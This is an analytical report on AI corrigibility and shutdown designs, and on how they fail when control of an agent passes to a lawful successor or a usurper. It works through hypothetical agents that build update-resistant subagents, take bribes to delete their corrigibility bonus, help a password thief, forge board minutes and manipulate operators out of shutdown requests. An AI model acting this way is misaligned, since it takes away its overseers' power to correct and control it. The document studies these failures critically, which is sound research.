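The paper's refusals and penalty, mentioned earlier, address two different reasons an agent might build subagents that resist updates. First, humans can't later turn such subagents away from the agent's goal, so the paper extends the free refusal to everything the agent creates, and to everything those creations create, then rewards the agent as if it refused. Second, such subagents may take fewer resources to build, so the penalty has to exceed anything the agent could gain by building them. For the 20 automated jobs, a penalty of 2 points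 would be enough.

If the penalty makthe agent give up something worth 50 points, the agent will sacrifice up to 50 points to find a way to get it that isn't on the designer's list of penalised actions. *Defining corrigible and useful goals* acknowledges that nobody has fully defined what counts as creating an agent, but expresses the hope that training can generalise from examples.

Vetoes also create two problems. An update to a job needs the approval of every active agent above it, so B would need the consent of any old system that A had left running. And if some updates would help the agent's goal, the reward must also reflect the best combination of updates to accept, which for 20 jobs that need separate decisions means over a million possible combinations.

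The agent can be bribed to tamper with the transformation itself. Theorem 4 of the first version shows that the agent won't change its goal just because the new goal would be easier to satisfy, since it receives its payment before it acts, when tampering can no longer raise that payment. But suppose that A, before handing over, offers a bigger budget if the agent deletes its bonus for accepting updates. The budget counts towards A's goals, and the agent cares only about its next payment, so losing later bonuses doesn't matter to it. It would accept even the smallest such offer, whereas Holtman's agent refused small bribes.

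### Learning what refusal would bring

In the comments on *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, one reader questions whether developers could train such an agent. To estimate the value of refusing, they would have to run the agent for many steps in a setting where it resists updates, which seems feasible only in simulation. The reply is that a pretrained model would need less of this training, and that training outside a simulation is difficult for advanced AI in general. That is a fair answer for ordinary tasks, but overseers change rarely, and a company can't train its AI by letting it ignore new chief executives.

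The post accepts that the agent must sometimes refuse during training, and conjectures that the refusal rate could fall to zero. It suggests making each refusal independent, so that people can resend an important update. If the agent refused 5 per cent of the time, the chance of three refusals in a row would be 1 in 8,000.

The same reader doubts the assumption that the agent chooses actions based on what they cause, since language models can adopt other decision theories. The reply proposes training models to reason causally but admits that this might not be robust. The post lists this reliance on causal reasoning as one of its two biggest theoretical limitations, along with the lack of a definition of creating an agent.

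The agent accepts updates however wrong its forecast is, because both versions of an action use the same figure, but a wrong forecast can affect whether it lobbies. If the agent believed that 30 per cent of its refusals would fail, B would be worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76, and the agent would gain 7.2 points by sacrificing 5 to lobby for A. The post's remedy is to base the forecast only on cases where the refusal succeeds, which would bring B back to 100.

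## Why indifference does not distinguish a lawful overseer from a usurper

Someone can take control of an AI system without any right to it, for instance by stealing the overseer's password or forging the minutes of a board meeting. The compensation formula gives the agent no reason to prevent this, because it depends on how well the agent expects to do under each overseer, not on how that overseer came to be in charge. The shutdown papers don't discuss usurpers, so this report's calculations for usurpers are its own application of the published formulas.

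### A stolen password

Suppose A is the lawful overseer, and B has a 20 per cent chance of stealing A's password. The agent can score 100 under A and 60 under B. Guarding the password would cut the chance of theft to 1 per cent and lower the agent's score by 1 point, whoever ends up in charge.

| | Leave the password unguarded | Guard it |
|---|---|---|
| No compensation | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92 | 0.99 × 99 + 0.01 × 59 = 98.6 |
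| Compensation if B takes control | 100 | 99 |

Only the uncompensated agent guards A's password. This follows from Theorem 4, because guarding the password counts as lobbying for A in the formula.

The agent would even help the thief for a small reward. If B offered computing time worth 1 point to A's projects in exchange for the password, the agent's value would rise from 100 to 101, as long as the theft might still fail.

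As with the handover software, the agent would do the work if A valued it enough. But after losing an election, A could also order the agent to guard the password to keep a lawful successor out.

Holtman warns that hostile forces may be strong enough to break an agent's safety features, but a thief with a valid password can take control without breaking them. He later proves that an agent is indifferent to who or what controls its input terminal, and the proof applies whether the controller is a thief or a new chief executive. An agent that accepts any update from a designated channel has the same weakness.

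### Compensation for lawful handovers only

The designer could restrict compensation to lawful handovers. Suppose the agent can score 120 under another possible overseer, C, and still 100 under A.

| New overseer | Lawful takeover | Unlawful takeover |
|---|---|---|
| B | 60 + 40 = 100 | 60 |
| C | 120 − 20 = 100 | 120 |

The agent now guards the password against B, because B's theft would leave it 40 points worse off. But it gains 20 points if C steals the password, so it has a reason to help C. It would also rather see C seize the office than win it fairly. If C were about to win a fair vote, the agent could gain by leaving some shareholders off the invitation list, as long as this made the vote invalid and C took charge anyway.

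Somebody also has to certify which takeovers are lawful, say the company's audit committee. Once B has stolen control, a ruling that the takeover was lawful is worth 40 points to the agent. If the agent can get that ruling by forging minutes, and loses 2 points in doing so that the compensation doesn't make up for, B's theft is worth 98 points to it.

The chance to forge minutes also removes the agent's reason to guard the password, because the agent can make a theft look lawful with little loss of utility. Leaving the password unguarded is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 98 = 99.6, and guarding it is worth 0.99 × 99 + 0.01 × 97 = 98.98.

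The designer could deal with C by compensating the agent for every takeover and deducting a fixed penalty, say 30 points, for unlawful ones. A theft by either B or C would then be worth 70 points, so the agent would no longer welcome C. But a favourable ruling would be worth 30 points in both cases, so the agent would still forge the minutes.

A smaller penalty doesn't help, because the agent guards the password only if the penalty is above about 5.3 points but forges minutes if it is above 2. If forgery lost the agent 10 points, any penalty between 5.3 and 10 would make it guard the password without giving it a reason to forge anything. The scheme therefore needs a certifier that is hard to corrupt, much as Holtman's button had to be hard to tamper with.

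The penalty can also lead the agent to oppose lawful successors. If B wins a fair election but there is a 10 per cent chance that the committee will wrongly rule it invalid while B stays in charge, B's victory is worth only 97 to the agent, which then has a reason to keep A in office.

The usurper may also be A. If A loses the election and refuses to leave, there is no takeover to penalise, so the agent still counts A as worth 100. The designer would have to extend the penalty to incumbents who overstay, which would give the agent a stake in the committee's ruling on every election.

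One way to protect the certifier is to base the penalty on the ruling the committee would have made without the agent's influence, as in the counterfactual methods described earlier. Forging minutes would then gain the agent nothing. But if only the agent noticed the theft, the committee would not have known about it without the agent's influence and might have ruled the takeover lawful, so the agent could escape the penalty for the thefts it was best placed to prevent.

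### Vigilance and Proposition 16

*Human Control* sets out when indifference keeps a human in control of shutdown. It calls an agent shutdown instructable if three things hold:

- **Obedience.** The agent shuts down whenever the human requests it.
- **Vigilance.** The human requests shutdown whenever, on the information available to them, letting the agent continue has lower expected utility than shutting it down.
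- **Caution.** Shutting down has an expected utility of at least zero for the human. This rules out an agent that avoids shutdown by making itself indispensable.

The paper proves that such an agent gives the human an expected utility of at least zero. Its Proposition 16 then gives four conditions under which utility indifference produces a slightly weaker version of this property, where the agent obeys the requests it actually receives but might not have obeyed others:

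1. The human stays vigilant whenever the agent's early actions are the best ones for its normal goal in the cases without a shutdown request.
2. After any such early actions, the agent is still able to obey.
3. Every instruction has a nonzero probability, whatever the agent does.
4. Shutting down never has a negative expected utility for the human.

The proof is short. An indifferent agent chooses its early actions as if no shutdown request will come, so conditions 1 and 2 ensure that the human is vigilant and the agent can obey. Condition 4 ensures caution. The designer then makes the penalty for ignoring a request large enough that the agent obeys. Indifference contributes rather little to the result, because the conditions assume most of what a designer would want indifference to achieve.

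Condition 1 can easily fail. In one of the paper's examples, an operator is equally likely to want the agent on or off, and the agent can manipulate the operator into not requesting a shutdown they would have wanted. Manipulation earns the agent more of its normal reward, so the indifferent agent manipulates the operator and then obeys every instruction. The operator's expected utility is −0.25, worse than if the agent had shut down.

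Vigilance depends on who the overseer is, because the definition uses that person's own utility function and information. *Human Control* states that an agent is shutdown instructable only relative to a particular human and interaction. Suppose a plan would gain 20 points for B and lose 50 for the company. If B has stolen control, she can let the plan run and still be vigilant by her own standards. If all four conditions hold for B, then by Proposition 16 indifference keeps her in control.

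A lawful successor can satisfy the definition and still be a much weaker check than A. Suppose one plan in ten is harmful and scores −50, the rest score 10, and shutting down scores 0. A recognises and stops the harmful plans, for an average score of 9. B can't tell the plans apart. The average plan scores 4, so B lets them all run and counts as vigilant for doing so. If harmful plans scored −100, the average would be −1, and a vigilant B would have to stop every plan.

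Another theorem in the paper comes closer to describing a handover. It covers changes in the human's values and behaviour, and shows that the agent will still do at least as well as shutdown by the new values, for every change that preserves vigilance, if and only if the agent is obedient and ensures vigilance. The theorem is meant for a person who changes their mind, but replacing A with B also changes the values and behaviour of the human in charge. The theorem would apply to B whether B took office lawfully or unlawfully.

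*Human Control* also proposes an algorithm that could distinguish a lawful overseer from a usurper. The algorithm maximises the agent's reward subject to constraints of obedience, vigilance and caution. If the designer defined "the human" as the lawful holder of the office, the agent would have to keep that person's shutdown requests working, so it couldn't let a thief lock them out. However, checking vigilance and caution directly requires the human's true utility function, and the paper acknowledges that a designer who had this function could simply build an agent to maximise it. The designer would also need a test of lawfulness that the agent couldn't influence, which is the certification problem again.

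### Act-based agents

Some designs drop indifference and give the agent a reason to care about the position of its principal, the person or group it serves. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano's act-based agents, which *Human Control* also calls approval-directed, do what their overseer would prefer in the short term. Overseers usually prefer an agent that accepts correction. Such an agent switches off because its overseer wants it to, so the designer doesn't have to balance the utility of switching off against the utility of staying on.

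The principal is the person whose preferences the agent is trying to satisfy. If that person is A, the agent will guard A's password, because A would want it guarded. The agent would also try to help A resist a lawful replacement if A wanted to cling to office, but it would try to help with a smooth handover if A accepted the board's authority.

Critics of this approach argue that correction is safe only while the agent understands its overseer's preferences. If the agent overestimates how much people value happiness, reporting this error could lead them to correct the agent and make future people less happy, which the agent would count as a loss. In a handover, an agent that overestimated A's wish to stay in office might resist a successor whom A was content to accept.

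### Corrigibility as the only goal

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes training language models whose sole objective is to empower "designated" human principals to guide, correct and control them. Such a model would protect its principal's password because a theft would end the principal's control. It would also repair the handover software if its principal needed it.

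The paper doesn't settle who designates the principal, but it lists several places where a model could store its understanding of who the principal is and what they want, including the conversation history, a written prompt, the model's weights and an external database. Potham and Harms plan to compare these on criteria including how easily people can update them and how well they resist manipulation. These two aims conflict in handovers. If a company can replace A with B by editing one line of a prompt, a thief can do the same. Storing that understanding in the weights would make theft harder, but every lawful handover would need more training.

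Potham and Harms leave ambiguous authority to be handled by adversarial testing, and they leave oversight by teams to later research. They also call for programmes to certify that principals are competent and ethically grounded. Certification would help a board choose between B and C, but a qualified person could still take control with a stolen password.

The agent's response to a lawful replacement depends heavily on how the designer defines the principal. If the principal is A personally, and the board dismisses A against A's wishes, the agent's only goal gives it a reason to keep A in control. If A names B as successor, the agent should switch to B. If A and B are joint principals, the agent is meant to refuse an order from B to stop serving A without A's consent. But if B orders it to shut down so that B can reprogram it, the agent should warn A and then shut down without resisting,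 which gives A only limited protection.

Making the whole board the principal, and leaving its disputes to the courts, would avoid some of these problems. The board could then dismiss A without the agent treating this as an attack on its principal. But groups often want inconsistent things, and it is unclear how the agent should act if the board splits into two factions that each claim to be the lawful board.

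Critics also worry that training could give the agent the wrong goal. A model that serves A's judgement could behave identically to one that serves whatever A would say after skilful manipulation, until the models became capable of such manipulation. It is also difficult to separate manipulating a person from informing them, which matters a great deal if the agent is the board's main source of information about a disputed appointment.

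In an interview with Robert Wilbin, Harms calls the agenda "extremely dangerous" and says that slowing capabilities research would be much wiser, if it were possible. The interview summary also describes the resulting agents as "amoral". If a usurper became the principal, such an agent would defend the usurper as well as it had defended A. An indifferent agent would at least do nothing to keep the usurper in place.

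### Separately ranked safety goals

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks deference to the human first among its five utilities. The deference term gives the agent 1 point for waiting for approval and takes away 1 point for acting without approval or shutting itself down. The human in the model is a single fixed player, so the principal is whoever is able to approve the agent's actions.

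The second utility, which protects access to the off-switch, doesn't specify who should have that access either. If B steals A's password and the switch still works for B, the penalty is zero. The agent therefore has no reason to defend A against either a lawful successor or a thief.

For longer interactions, the paper adds a measure, from 0 to 1, of how much control the human has lost. A corrigible agent may not take any action that raises the expected loss of control above what it would be if the agent did nothing. Giving B the password could break this rule if the designer scored that action as risky, but standing by during the theft would not, because the rule compares each action with doing nothing. An agent that follows this rule is better than the compensated agent, which would hand over the password to gain 1 point.

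The guarantee about the meter is weak in any case. Even if the agent breaks no safety rules, the paper's formula only limits the chance that the meter passes 0.5 over 100 rounds to about 99.9 per cent.

The paper also proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent. An agent can defer, preserve the switch and avoid manipulation while its work does the human more harm than good. To show that its design is beneficial, the paper assumes a vigilant human, as *Human Control* does. A usurper who is vigilant on her own behalf would satisfy that assumption without protecting the company.

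The paper's fixed-length safety check has a similar limit. The auditor doesn't need to see the agent's weights or user records, so a company could in principle check a system that a thief controlled. But a system that obeyed the thief would pass, because the check tests for corrigibility and the thief now fills the human's role in the model.

According to the summary of Wilbin's interview, combining corrigibility with another useful goal is fragile because that goal creates drives that work against corrigibility. The weights in *Core Safety Values* are a reasonable way to handle conflicts between obedience and the task, but they don't help the agent choose between two people who both claim its obedience.

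### Developers' rules on illegitimate control

AI developers also publish rules about whom their models should obey. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026) names Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude and their users as principals. Where they disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say. The stated reason is that current laws and norms make Anthropic responsible for training and overseeing Claude. Under this rule, a chief executive who took office through the company's official processes would inherit Anthropic's authority over Claude, while an employee who trained the model in secret would have none.

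Under the constitution, Claude should withdraw its help and become passive if it has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights or is training it without authorisation. The same applies if Anthropic's official processes engage in extreme misconduct. Even then, Claude should not deceive anyone, sabotage work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist shutdown or retraining. These limits would rule out what Claude Opus 4 did in the test involving the Wagner militia.

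Under the rule, a model responds differently to lawful and unlawful control but doesn't have to fight for its lawful overseer. It would refuse to work for a thief, though the thief could retrain it until it cooperated. But not fighting also limits the damage when the model misjudges whether control is legitimate. The model has to make that judgment itself, and one that preferred A might be too quick to see B's appointment as a coup. If it followed the rest of the rule, it would stop working for B but wouldn't try to put A back in charge.

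The constitution also forbids Claude from helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate military, economic or societal control. It suggests judging legitimacy by whether the process is fair, whether the power remains accountable and whether the action is open. These tests apply quite well to a usurper with a stolen password, although the absolute prohibition is meant for much larger seizures of power.

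OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions mainly by where they come from. OpenAI's rules outrank instructions from developers who build on its models, which outrank instructions from users. A user can't gain a developer's authority just by claiming to be a developer. But someone who broke into a developer's account could send instructions through it, and the model couldn't tell from the ranking alone that the sender had changed.
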